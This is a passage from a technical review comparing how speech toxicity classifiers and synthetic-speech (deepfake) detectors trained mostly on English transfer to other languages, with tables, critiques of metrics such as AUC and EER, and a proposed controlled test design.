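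Two classifiers with the same AUC can differ in how useful they are to a moderator, as an extreme example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 abusive and 900 harmless clips. Classifier A scores 60 of the abusive clips above every harmless clip and scatters the other 40 at random among the harmless ones. Those 40 score higher than half of the harmless clips on average, so the AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Classifier B gives its highest scores to 180 harmless clips, followed by all 100 abusive clips and then the remaining 720 harmless ones. Every abusive clip scores above 720 of the 900 harmless clips, so the AUC is again 0.80. With A, a moderator could catch 60% of the abusive clips with no false alarms, but with B they would have to flag 180 harmless clips before catching any abusive ones.

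AUC is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and most of that range is irrelevant to moderation. In the French test, a precision of 0.3 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 7% for the zero-shot classifier and 11% for the other classifier. At this precision, seven out of ten flagged clips are harmless, so a platform that penalises speakers automatically would have to be much stricter. Costa-jussà and colleagues don't report recall at a stricter setting, so the loss of recall that matters most to such a platform is unknown.

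Recall at a fixed precision is also a poor basis for comparing languages, because it depends on how common toxic clips are. About 18% of the Danish clips in the larger test set were toxic, so a classifier can reach a precision of 0.3 by flagging toxic clips at just twice the rate of harmless ones. Both versions caught over 90% of the toxic Danish clips. In Bengali, where under 3% of clips were toxic, a classifier has to flag toxic clips at about 16 times the rate of harmless ones to reach the same precision. The zero-shot classifier caught 11% of the toxic Bengali clips and the other caught 45%. A stricter threshold might have revealed a difference in Danish too, so the Danish result doesn't show that labels in Danish are useless.

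### Limits of the MuTox comparison

The zero-shot classifier was trained on Spanish as well as English. Its training data included 2,730 toxic clips in Spanish, 2,270 new ones in English, and another 2,455 in English from DeToxy. A classifier trained only on English might do worse, but the experiment can't show by how much. The classifier also benefited from SONAR, which had already been trained to place sentences with the same meaning close together across languages. A head on an ordinary speech encoder would not have that advantage.

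The classifier trained with target-language labels is a weak comparison, because the training sets in the 28 added languages contained only 39 to 363 toxic clips each, which is very little for learning a language's insults. The recall gap of about 0.10 therefore measures the gain from a small amount of labelling. A platform that labelled several thousand toxic clips per language would probably see a larger gap.

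Some of the test sets are also small. The larger Bengali set has 38 toxic clips and the smaller one has 20. The zero-shot AUC of 0.87 on the larger set has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, by a standard approximation. Scores for single languages vary by about that much between test sets. The same zero-shot classifier had an AUC of 0.72 on one Czech test set and 0.85 on the other. The averages over 28 languages are more reliable than the score for any single language.

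Even with training labels in all 30 languages, the AUC on English speech was only 0.61 to 0.63, the lowest of any language, while Finnish reached 0.90 to 0.91 with about a tenth as many training clips. Costa-jussà and colleagues selected the English and Spanish clips differently from the rest, which probably made them harder. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of general-purpose audio models that can answer questions about a recording, found that these models were most accurate on MuTox's French and Indonesian clips and least accurate on the Vietnamese and English ones. It suggests that the English clips may be harder or better curated, or that standards of toxicity differ between cultures.

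An AUC of 0.77 in other languages and 0.62 in English therefore doesn't mean the classifier works better in other languages. Comparing the two classifiers within one language is still valid, because both were tested on the same clips.

### Transfer between Indian languages

ADIMA, the collection of ShareChat recordings, provides a second test, with five source languages, none of them English. Gupta, Sharon and colleagues (2022) sampled the recordings from public chatroom conversations that users had reported as abusive. The full collection has 65 hours of speech from 6,446 people, in clips of about 20 seconds. Three annotators per language marked a clip as abusive if it contained swear words or abusive phrases. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

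The team extracted features with CLSRIL-23, a version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on Indian languages, and trained a small classifier on one language at a time. The table gives the macro-averaged F1, in per cent, for each pair of training and test languages.

| Training language | Hindi | Bengali | Punjabi | Kannada | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 79.5 | 77.0 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 74.7 |
| Bengali | 78.3 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
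| Punjabi | 78.5 | 77.1 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| Kannada | 78.3 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Tamil | 77.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| All five | 80.7 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 78.4 | 75.2 |

Classifiers averaged 77.6 both when tested on the language they were trained on (five combinations) and when tested on a different one (20 combinations). A classifier trained on Hindi did better on Tamil than one trained on Tamil, 74.7 against 73.3, but that difference is too small to mean much. Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024), in *Towards Cross-Lingual Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Settings with Few-Shot Learning*, count 371 Tamil clips in the test set, so 1.4 points correspond to roughly five clips. Training on all five languages together gave the best or joint-best result in every language except Kannada.

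Gupta and colleagues suggest that their classifiers relied on pitch, emotion and intensity more than on particular words. One of their results supports this. On Hindi, features from a network trained to recognise sounds in general scored 78.6, almost as high as the 79.5 from CLSRIL-23, even though such a network probably encodes little about Hindi vocabulary.

However, CLSRIL-23's pretraining might have contributed some knowledge of words. The acoustic-only classifiers of Spiesberger and colleagues, which had no such help, support the explanation for intensity but not for pitch. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) compared five frozen encoders on ADIMA, with labels from all ten languages. The scores ranged only from 75.6 to 77.2. A wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on English alone scored highest,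 slightly ahead of a multilingual encoder pretrained on seven of the ten languages. Pretraining on the target languages therefore seems to matter little on this dataset.

The 2026 study also reports that withholding the target language's labels made almost no difference, with an average score of 76.8 either way. That result is less convincing because the two scores are identical to the last printed decimal in seven of the ten languages, which is unlikely if the training data really differed.

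The link between loudness and abuse might also be a quirk of how the clips were produced. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the median loudness of harmless clips was less than a quarter of that of abusive ones. A quarter of the harmless clips had at most 0.4 voiced segments a second, which suggests that some contain long stretches with hardly any speech. A classifier could score well on such data partly by detecting whether anyone is talking much, but that wouldn't help in a game where everybody is shouting.

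The choice of languages limits the result further. Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi are related. Kannada and Tamil belong to a different family, but speakers of all five use the same platform, often mix languages, and borrow words from one another and from English, probably including swear words. A Hindi-trained classifier might recognise some insults in a Tamil conversation because both languages use them. An English-trained classifier would have fewer shared words to recognise in Finnish or Vietnamese.

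ADIMA's labels also make transfer easier, because every abusive clip contains at least one profane word. People often swear loudly, and profanity is comparatively easy to detect. In an English experiment by Liu and colleagues at Roblox, the baseline classifier had an average precision (precision averaged over the levels of recall) of 94% for profanity but only 37% for bullying and 35% for sexual or romantic advances, partly because profanity was far more common in the test set. Good transfer on ADIMA is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier can detect calm threats or insults made of ordinary words, for which it has to understand the language.

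### English as the only source

Few studies train a detector on English labels alone and then test it on abusive speech in other languages, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so across a range of languages. For written hate speech, by contrast, *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains a classifier on each of 14 languages and tests it on all the others.

Companies have the data to run the same experiment on speech. Liu and colleagues had over 4,000 hours of English voice chat with automatic labels, and smaller amounts of Spanish, French, German and Portuguese. But they trained their multilingual classifier on all five languages together, so its scores don't show how well a classifier trained only on the English labels would have worked in the other languages.

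*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes OmniTOX, a successor to the MuTox classifier with a newer encoder, and repeats the earlier comparison on 30 languages from the MuTox data. OmniTOX had a mean AUC of 0.82 when trained with only English and Spanish labels, and 0.85 with labels in all 30 languages. The fully trained original MuTox classifier scored 0.80, so a better encoder can make up for missing labels, at least by this measure. OmniTOX apparently scores written sentences, so the result doesn't include errors from processing audio. As with the earlier AUCs, the study gives no recall at a fixed precision or false positive rate.

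An outside test of MuTox gave a much worse result. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTone*, collected Mandarin speech from the web and had native speakers label it. On 5,207 test clips, about a third of them toxic, they compared the MuTox classifier with a new one that used the same SONAR speech encoder but learned from some 42,000 of their own Mandarin clips:

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 |
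|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox | 21.7% | 45.8% | 0.29 |
| SONAR with the new Mandarin labels | 50.3% | 58.4% | 0.54 |

The second classifier had higher recall and higher precision, so changing MuTox's threshold would probably not have closed the gap. Both classifiers used the same encoder, so most of the difference must come from the labelled data.

Those data differ in more than language. The new labels count sarcasm and dismissive remarks as toxic, which the MuTox guidelines don't list. Luo and colleagues don't say whether their copy of MuTox was trained on the Mandarin clips in the original dataset. If it was, then a thousand or so labelled clips in a language may not be enough when the recordings and the definition of toxicity change. The choice of clips clearly matters, because the word-list detector that found none of the toxic Mandarin clips in Costa-jussà and colleagues' tests found 44%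 of those in this test.

*SynHate* (Ranjan, Pipariya and colleagues, 2025) built on MuTox and ADIMA to test hate speech detection in real and synthetic voices in 37 languages, and found marked differences between languages. *Multimodal Zero-Shot Framework for Deepfake Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Ranjan, Ayinala and colleagues, 2025) reports good zero-shot results on synthesised speech in English and five Indian languages. Synthetic voices reading hateful text may lack the loudness and anger that helped the classifiers on ADIMA, so classifiers would have to rely more on the words. Neither dataset was designed to isolate the effect of English labels. *Beyond Content* (2026) separates toxicity in the words from toxicity in the tone, which would be useful in a transfer test, but its own detector uses an encoder pretrained on English.

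Sankaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether an English-trained model could detect abuse without being trained on labelled examples of it. They used CLAP, which was trained on English audio and text to match sounds with written descriptions. They gave it two English descriptions, one of abusive speech and one of normal speech, and assigned each ADIMA clip to the closer description. The average macro F1 over the ten languages was between 54% and 66%, depending on the wording, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A small classifier trained on ADIMA's labels, using the same frozen audio encoder, reached 77%. The encoder had learned much of the relevant information from English audio, but using it well required labelled examples of abuse.

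## Testing English-trained detectors of synthetic speech in other languages

A detector of synthetic speech trained on English may fail in other languages, even though it doesn't need to understand the words. It may have learned to recognize the traces that synthesis software leaves in the signal, or it may have learned what genuine English recordings usually sound like and flag anything unusual. Both approaches give much the same scores on English test clips, so good results there don't show which one the detector uses.

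In theory, the best score for a clip x compares how probable it is among fakes and among genuine recordings:

s(x) = log p(x | fake) − log p(x | bona fide)

English training data determine this difference only for the kinds of sound they contain. A Polish sentence full of consonant clusters is improbable under both distributions, and the training data don't determine which probability is lower. The detector may therefore reject genuine Polish speakers, accept synthetic Polish speech, or both.

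The traces of synthesis can also vary with the language. A synthesiser trained on thousands of hours of English but only a few hours of Welsh will probably make more mistakes in Welsh, which makes the Welsh fakes easier to detect. A change of language can therefore raise a detector's accuracy as well as lower it. English-trained detectors have sometimes done better on French, Italian and Polish than on English.

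### Partial fakes in eight languages

Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) report the largest performance losses in *HQ-MPSD*, which uses partial fakes, genuine recordings with a few words replaced by synthetic speech. They took audiobook recordings in eight European languages and used the XTTSv2 voice-cloning system to regenerate each sentence in the narrator's voice. They matched the loudness and tonal balance of the two versions, cut synthetic words into the genuine recording at word boundaries, and blended each join over 30 milliseconds. They also added noise and room echo. Earlier collections of partial fakes had rough joins, which a detector could find without learning anything about synthetic speech.

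They then trained five detectors on the English clips alone and measured the EER in all eight languages:

| Detector's input or design | English | Range over the other seven languages | Average of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDAM, designed for partial fakes | 0.3% | 27–36% | 31% |
| XLS-R, an encoder pretrained on 128 languages | 0.6% | 41–44% | 43% |
| SincNet, a set of learned sound filters | 0.9% | 37–47% | 41% |
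| Spectrogram | 2.5% | 37–55% | 46% |
| MFCCs | 4.3% | 22–31% | 27% |

MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) are a hand-designed summary of the broad shape of the sound spectrum. The detector that used them was the worst in English but the best in five of the other seven languages. Li, Alber and colleagues suggest this may be because MFCCs discard fine phonetic detail. TDAM, which did better in Spanish and Italian, detects irregularities over time, which may depend less on the language. It is one of two detectors that use the multilingual encoder XLS-R, and the two differed by about 12 points on average in the other languages.

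A separate threshold for each language would not have lowered these EERs. Averaged over the five detectors, the EER was highest for Dutch, at 41%, and lowest for Portuguese, at 34%. Dutch is the closest relative of English in the set, so unfamiliar speech sounds are unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

The study did not train a detector in any of the other languages, so we can't tell from it how much target-language labels would have helped. Two detectors trained on PartialSpoof, an older English collection, had EERs of 51% and 57% on the English part of HQ-MPSD. Changing the dataset within English raised the error rate at least as much as changing the language did. The comparison between languages is better controlled, because the team made all eight parts of HQ-MPSD in the same way, but the narrators, the original recordings and the quality of XTTSv2's output could still differ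 between languages.

### Whole fakes in 66 languages

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, tested far more languages. Their collection, LRLspoof, contains 2,732 hours of wholly synthetic speech in 66 languages, made with 24 open-source synthesisers. They ran 11 publicly available detectors on it without further training. They set each detector's threshold at the point where it accepted fake speech and rejected real speech at equal rates on a pool of six existing benchmarks, five in English and one in Chinese. They kept that threshold for every language and measured the share of fakes the detector rejected.

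A detector called nes2net rejected 99.8% of the Chechen fakes but only 0.01% of the Catalan ones. Different synthesisers made those two sets, so comparisons between languages that share a synthesiser are more informative. The detector aasist3 rejected over 99% of the Danish fakes made with the synthesiser Piper but only 0.2% of the Welsh ones. For fakes made with Parler-TTS, another detector's rejection rates for English and Polish differed by 94 percentage points.

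The detectors also disagreed about which languages were hard. On the same Piper clips, nes2net rejected 97% of the Welsh fakes and 0.1% of the Danish ones, the reverse of aasist3. Neither set was hard in general, so each detector must have reacted to particular features of the clips. (The paper's tables disagree by almost 20 points on some of these gaps, but the gaps are large in either version.)

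Those features may not have been linguistic. Borodin and colleagues used each synthesiser's default voice for the language, and Piper's voices are separate models trained on different people's recordings. A Danish and a Welsh clip from Piper therefore differ in speaker, microphone and training data as well as language. Borodin and colleagues also chose these pairs as the most illustrative, so the pairs are extremes and are weak evidence of the typical difference between two languages.

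Borodin and colleagues deliberately left genuine speech out of LRLspoof, because a detector could have identified genuine recordings taken from existing collections by their recording conditions. As a result, a detector that rejected every clip, genuine or fake, would score 100%. The results also can't show whether a detector with a low rejection rate ranks fakes and genuine clips wrongly or only needs a different threshold in that language.

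Most of the detectors did poorly even in English, the natural baseline. Seven of the 11 rejected less than 14% of the English fakes, and one rejected less than 1%. nes2net rejected only 8% of Polish fakes, but it rejected 6% of English ones, so it didn't lose accuracy by moving to Polish. On the paper's own averages, ten of the 11 detectors rejected a larger share of fakes in the 45 low-resource languages than in all 66, which contradicts its statement that several did noticeably worse in low-resource languages. Fakes in these languages may be easier to detect because the synthesisers available for them leave more obvious traces.

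In *Revealing Cross-Lingual Bias in Synthetic Speech Detection under Controlled Conditions*, Moreno, Lima and colleagues (2025) controlled more tightly for how the fakes were made. They trained one detector on English only and tested it on fakes in ten languages, all produced by a single synthesiser with the same settings. Detection still differed significantly between languages. This is better evidence that the language of a fake affects detection, although the synthesiser could still produce better speech in some languages than in others.

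### Tests with little loss

Some detectors have transferred almost perfectly. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechFake*, trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages. The genuine clips came from Common Voice and the fakes from six multilingual synthesisers, all of which also supplied training clips. One detector, AASIST, learned directly from the waveform, and the other put the XLS-R encoder in front of AASIST. The EERs depended on both the encoder and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data:

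| Detector | Epochs | English | Chinese | French | Hindi | Korean | 37 smaller languages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 20 | 0.81% | 2.14% | 22.54% | 26.06% | 4.39% | 6.03% |
| AASIST | 50 | 0.60% | 3.48% | 9.70% | 20.25% | 3.46% | 4.93% |
| XLS-R and AASIST | 20 | 0.27% | 1.38% | 12.08% | 11.90% | 2.54% | 4.64% |
| XLS-R and AASIST | 50 | 0.15% | 0.29% | 0.42% | 0.98% | 0.03% | 0.23% |

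After 20 epochs, the XLS-R detector's English results suggested that training was complete, but it was still wrong on about one French clip in eight. Thirty more epochs almost eliminated those errors. AASIST alone never caught up in Hindi. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to XLS-R's multilingual pretraining, which is plausible, but XLS-R is also a far larger network trained on far more audio.

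Part of this success may come from background noise in the recordings. In every language, Common Voice volunteers record at home on their own microphones, while synthesisers mostly produce clean speech. A detector that learned to associate household noise with genuine speech would do well in all 46 languages.

In *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?*, Li, Chen and Wei (2024) found that a detector fine-tuned only on English can lose little accuracy in other languages. They fine-tuned several encoders on WaveFake, an English dataset of fakes from six vocoders (the components of synthesisers that produce the final waveform), and tested them on MLAAD, a collection of fakes from 82 synthesisers in 38 languages. Wav2Vec2-BERT, an encoder pretrained on 4.5 million hours of speech in more than 143 languages, had an average EER of 1.0% across the test languages, compared with 15% for AASIST.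 The number of pretraining languages does not fully explain the results, because HuBERT, pretrained on English, reached 7%, while the large version of Whisper, pretrained on 96 languages, had an EER of 17%.

Oddly, Wav2Vec2-BERT did worse in English than in any other language. The paper gives its English EER as 2.24%, but this must be a misprint for 22.4%, since the accuracy for the same test is 77.6% and only 22.4% produces the stated average. Its EER averaged 0.4% over the other 37 languages.

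English fakes may be harder to detect because the most advanced synthesisers tend to support English first. The choice of genuine speech could also explain the result. MLAAD contains only fakes, and Li, Chen and Wei don't say which genuine recordings they compared them with. They used English audiobooks in another test in the same paper. If they did the same here, a detector that classified all non-English speech as fake would have scored very well in every language except English, which roughly matches the results.

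Li, Chen and Wei conclude that the realism of a fake affects detection more than its language does. Their best evidence is that the same Wav2Vec2-BERT detector had an EER of 22% on English speech from OpenAI's synthesiser and 40% on English and Mandarin speech from Seed-TTS. Both rates are far above its average across MLAAD.

Detectors trained on another language can also transfer to English. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) trained an XLS-R detector on Mandarin and found only a modest drop in performance on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021.

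### Changing the English training data

In *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Kukanov and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the performance English-trained detectors lose in other languages is due to language. Their results suggest that better English data can remove most of the loss, which would be unlikely if language were the main obstacle.

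One study first took seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on WaveFake, which includes both English and Japanese clips. The average EER was 36.6% on the English clips and 43.8% on a mixture of English and Japanese. On average, each detector's error rose by 20% relative to its own English result. But the detectors were already poor in English, and the mixture also contained fakes from an additional vocoder, so the 20% is a rough estimate for one pair of languages.

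Their remedy, called ACCENT, adds linguistic variety without collecting any foreign-language text. They gave English sentences to Google's text-to-speech engines for 78 other languages, which read them with a foreign accent. They added these fakes to the training data, and for a fair comparison they cut the enlarged set back to its original size. They also tried adding only fakes in 14 English accents. The EERs below are for a detector without a pretrained encoder:

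| English training data | Catalan, Hausa, Indonesian, Malay and Tamil | German, French, Dutch, Russian and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 33.5% | 21.1% |
| With English accents added, same size | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| With foreign accents added, same size | 26.7% | 18.8% |
| Public and private datasets | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Public and private datasets, with all accents | 4.6% | 1.0% |

The added fakes in the second and third rows all came from Google's software, but only the foreign-accented ones helped much, so the gain probably didn't come just from adding one more synthesiser. The 78 engines could still differ in ways unrelated to accent. The results are also noisy. When the team trained the public-data detector twice, its EER varied by about four points either way, more than the whole gain on German, French, Dutch, Russian and Chinese.

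Liu, Kukanov and colleagues estimate that language mismatch worsens performance by over 15%. They inferred this from ACCENT, which improved results by about 15% overall. They reason that the full effect must be larger because accented English can't remove all of it. The 15% improvement is relative, so it would lower an EER of 20% to about 17%. The estimate assumes that ACCENT helps only by reducing language mismatch, which the experiments can't establish.

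The private data had a much larger effect. It cut the EER from 33.5% to 5.7% on one group of languages and from 21.1% to 1.2% on the other, even though only about 340 of its clips (0.07%) were in other languages. Liu, Kukanov and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the private fakes, which came from more than 70 synthesisers. But the private data also included over 420,000 genuine recordings, which could have helped just as much by showing the detector a wider range of normal speech. Either way, most of the apparent language gap disappeared with very little non-English training data.

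The choice of English training data can also widen the gap in detection accuracy between languages. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) trained 96 combinations of encoder, classifier and training set under identical conditions. They compared the EERs of some of the strongest across 23 languages in MLAAD. When detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, the gap between a detector's best and worst language was 2 to 12 percentage points. When they were trained on CodecFake, another English dataset, it was 25 to 31 points. The fakes in CodecFake come from neural codecs, which compress speech into a short code and rebuild the waveform from it.

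German was hard for every CodecFake-trained detector, with EERs of 29% to 36%, while Estonian and Maltese were consistently easy. Irish was easy for detectors that used HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, with EERs of around 6%, but the one that used EAT had an EER of 43%. These differences depended on the training set and the encoder, so they can't be a fixed property of German or Irish. They probably reflect which synthesisers made the MLAAD fakes in each language and how closely the traces they left resembled those in the training data.

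El Kheir and colleagues conclude that CodecFake makes detectors less fair to speakers of different languages, but their fairness index improved with CodecFake for every encoder. The index is based on the Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, so it can improve even when the gap in percentage points grows. A detector with a small gap can still be inaccurate. With ASVspoof 2019 as training data, EAT had the smallest gap between languages, but its EER on a pooled set of speech benchmarks was about 58%, worse than guessing. *ML-ITW* (2026), a benchmark of social-media audio in 14 languages, found that the most accurate detectors were not consistently the most stable across languages.

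Detectors trained on the target language can still fail. In *DeepFense*, detectors trained on the Chinese dataset ADD 2023 had an average EER of 51% on Chinese test sets, compared with 28% for those trained on CodecFake. Detectors trained on the Spanish dataset HABLA averaged 25% across all 13 test sets, most of which are not in Spanish, and beat detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 or ASVspoof 5. El Kheir and colleagues attribute the Chinese failure to the synthesisers in ADD 2023. The dataset may also be faulty, or the detectors may have learned poorly from it, because they failed even on ADD 2023's own test clips.

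### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in several ways at once. For the encoder-based detectors, the main differences are these:

| Test | Languages of the training labels | Type of fake | Same synthesisers in training and test | EER in unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-MPSD, XLS-R | English | Partial | Yes | 41–44% |
| SpeechFake, XLS-R | English and Chinese | Whole | Yes | 0.03–0.98% in seven languages |
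| MLAAD, Wav2Vec2-BERT | English | Whole | Mostly not | 0.4% on average |

Partial fakes are harder to detect because most of the clip is genuine, but this alone can't explain the losses in HQ-MPSD. *SPADE* (2026) also used partial fakes from XTTSv2, in 12 languages, and trained models on one language to find the fake stretches within a clip. Moving to a new language increased the models' errors much less than moving to a new synthesiser. Transfer between two languages was sometimes better in one direction, so a model trained on Chinese could do well on Dutch without the reverse being true. The contrast with HQ-MPSD may be due to the training signal, since a model that must locate the fake words has to tell them apart from genuine speech by the same speaker in the same clip, while a detector trained with one label per clip can use any feature that separates the two sets of English files.

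The source of the recordings is a more plausible explanation. In HQ-MPSD, genuine and fake clips share narrators and most of their audio, which removes many accidental differences between them. SpeechFake compares synthetic speech with recordings of volunteers at home, and the source of the genuine speech in the MLAAD test is unspecified. A detector could therefore have relied most on recording conditions in SpeechFake and MLAAD, the two tests with the best transfer. Such conditions can have a large effect even when the language stays the same. Adding noise to the test clips raised the Mandarin-trained detector's EER from 0.8% to 16.2%.

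Overlap between the synthesisers used in training and testing clearly matters, but it doesn't explain the conflict by itself, because HQ-MPSD and SpeechFake both had full overlap and reached opposite results. Within SpeechFake, an XLS-R detector trained on text-to-speech fakes had an EER of 1.0% on other text-to-speech fakes, 9.8% on voice cloning and conversion, and 14.3% on vocoder output. Both increases are larger than any the fully trained XLS-R detector showed in an unseen language. *XMAD-Bench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, uses different speakers, synthesisers and audio sources for training and testing. According to a summary by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar material sometimes fell close to chance in this test.

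Li, Alber and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on English made XLS-R too specialised. SpeechFake offers some evidence against this, because longer training improved accuracy in unseen languages. But its training data included Chinese, so a cue that worked only in English would have failed on many of the training clips. Neither study tested a frozen XLS-R encoder, which would have checked the explanation directly. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, kept Whisper's encoder frozen and trained the rest of the detector on SpeechFake's English and Chinese clips. Its EER on five unseen languages was 4.5% to 7.1%, or 3.9% to 5.7% with two additions designed to make it more robust. Performance therefore didn't collapse with a frozen encoder, but it was worse than that of Huang and colleagues' XLS-R detector on the same five languages. The two detectors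 also used different encoders and training clips, so the comparison can't show whether freezing helped or hurt.

Similarity between languages may also affect transfer. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that transfer is hardest to languages far from the training languages, as measured with a language-identification model. Removing language information from the vectors lowered the EER with all six encoders tested, most of all for distant languages. This is fairly direct evidence that language causes some of the errors, although the procedure might also remove information about recording conditions. The effect of distance is harder to reconcile with the results for Dutch in HQ-MPSD and German in *DeepFense*, unless other differences outweighed their similarity to English.

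Language probably has a real but usually moderate effect, which narrow training data can make much worse. A detector trained on few synthesisers and few kinds of genuine recording is likely to rely on cues that happen to work in one English dataset. Those cues can fail in a new language or in another English dataset. The HQ-MPSD results are the hardest to explain this way, because the losses are very large even though the synthesiser and the processing stayed the same.

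### A test that isolates language

To isolate the effect of language, a test has to keep everything else as similar as possible, for genuine speech as well as for fakes. For English and Turkish, for example, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Record bilingual speakers reading similar texts in both languages, in the same room and with the same microphone. If that is too expensive, choose existing recordings that match in length, noise, file format and mix of speakers.
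2. Clone each speaker in both languages with the same multilingual synthesisers, and keep at least one synthesiser out of the training data. Ask native speakers to rate the fakes, since the same software may be better in one language.
3. Put genuine and fake clips through identical processing, including noise, compression and the trimming of silence.
4. Train one detector on English and another on Turkish, with equal numbers of clips, speakers and synthesisers. Test both detectors in both languages on speakers they haven't heard, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
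5. Test the English-trained detector on English from a different source as well, to compare the effect of a new language with that of a new dataset.
6. Report the EER together with both error rates at a threshold chosen on English.

Step 4 gives four error rates. Write E(a→b) for the EER of a detector trained on language a and tested on language b. Suppose that each error rate is the sum of a constant, a term for the quality of the training set, a term for the difficulty of the test set, and a penalty m when the two languages differ. Then

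m = ½[E(en→tr) + E(tr→en)] − ½[E(en→en) + E(tr→tr)]

Each training set and each test set appears once in each half of the formula, so the quality of the training sets and the difficulty of the test sets cancel out, leaving only the penalty. The assumption is only roughly true, because error rates can't fall below zero and the differences between them shrink as they get close to it.

Huang and colleagues reported that the XLS-R detector had an EER of 4.58% when trained and tested on English, and 4.51% when trained and tested on Chinese. The EER was 10.44% when the detector was trained on English and tested on Chinese, and 11.40% in the other direction. The average EER was therefore 10.92% across languages and 4.55% within the same language, a penalty of about 6.4 percentage points. For AASIST without XLS-R, the penalty was about 12.5 points, so the pretrained encoder roughly halved it.

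These figures still overstate the effect of language, because the English and Chinese halves of SpeechFake come from different recordings and partly from different synthesisers. Such differences can have a large effect. In the same study, the XLS-R detector trained on Chinese had an EER of 0.99% on the English test set of ASVspoof 2019, while the one trained on English had 5.28%. Huang and colleagues conclude that measuring the influence of language requires holding other variables constant, as steps 1 to 3 are meant to do.

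The four error rates also help diagnose a failure. If the English-trained detector does badly on Turkish and the Turkish-trained one does well, Turkish training data are worth collecting. If both do badly, the Turkish fakes are hard to detect or the detector's design is weak. If errors appear only with the withheld synthesiser, the detector needs training on fakes from more synthesisers, and those fakes can be in English. If the Turkish EER is low but the detector makes many errors at the English threshold, the team may only need to move the threshold.

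The test set must be large enough to show the difference. With 500 genuine and 500 fake clips in a language, an EER of 10% has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way, if the clips are independent. Clips from the same speaker are not independent, so 500 clips from 20 people give a much less certain result than 500 clips from 500 people. A team should calculate the margin by resampling whole speakers, and add new speakers before adding more clips from existing ones.

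## Using one representation for all languages

Few teams can collect thousands of labelled abusive clips in every language, but they can convert speech from all languages into one form and train a single classifier on it. The form can be text, usually in English, or a vector space in which sentences with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language. Both work better for detecting abusive speech than for detecting synthetic speech, because they keep the words and discard much of the sound.

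### Converting speech to text

A multilingual cascade can translate the transcript into English before the text classifier scores it. One English classifier can then serve every language that the recogniser and translator cover. The cascade also avoids some of the sound-alike errors described earlier. For example, a recogniser that covers Mandarin transcribes the filler *nèi ge* as 那个, which a translator translates as "that".

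Each step can lose the abuse. Let s be the share of abusive phrases that survive transcription, c the share of surviving phrases that the classifier catches, and f the share of garbled phrases that it flags anyway, perhaps because the rest of the sentence is hostile. Recall is then

R = s·c + (1 − s)·f

If 60% of abusive phrases survive transcription, and the classifier catches 80% of those and never flags a garbled one, recall is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Even a perfect text classifier would raise it only to 60%. If the transcript is also translated and 90% of insults keep their force in English, recall falls to 43%. Recall per clip can be higher than recall per phrase, because the cascade has two chances to flag a clip with two abusive phrases. Without translation, and if the errors are independent, it would catch at least one phrase in 1 − 0.52² = 73% of such clips.

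The share that survives transcription depends heavily on the language. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of recognisers from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser supported. The largest model's character error rate, roughly the share of characters it gets wrong, averaged 3.1% in the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed training speech and 18.0% in the 546 languages with less than 10 hours. If errors affected each character independently, a six-letter insult would be transcribed correctly 83% of the time at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. Real errors cluster in particular words, so both figures are probably too low, but a large gap would remain. A noisy voice chat would also produce more errors than the test recordings, many of which are clean speech from a handful of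 people per language.

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has a similar weakness. It was trained on about five million hours of web audio with imperfect transcripts and supports 99 languages. On a test set of eight languages with plenty of training data, its large version had a character error rate of 2.0%, slightly better than the 2.4% of Meta's largest model. On a different test set of 81 languages, it averaged 22.6%, compared with 5.6% for Meta's model. A cascade built on Whisper could therefore work well in Spanish but miss most of the abuse in another language that Whisper nominally supports.

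Some transcription errors keep the sound of a word but not its spelling. Keren and colleagues left German out of the training data to imitate an unsupported language, and one model then transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes". A German reader can understand that, but a text classifier trained on correctly spelled comments may not recognise it. Another version of the recogniser uses a few transcribed clips in the new language as examples. With ten examples, its character error rate across 32 languages left out of training was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the better of two recognisers without examples. That is low enough to make a cascade possible in an unsupported language, though it would still miss many insults.

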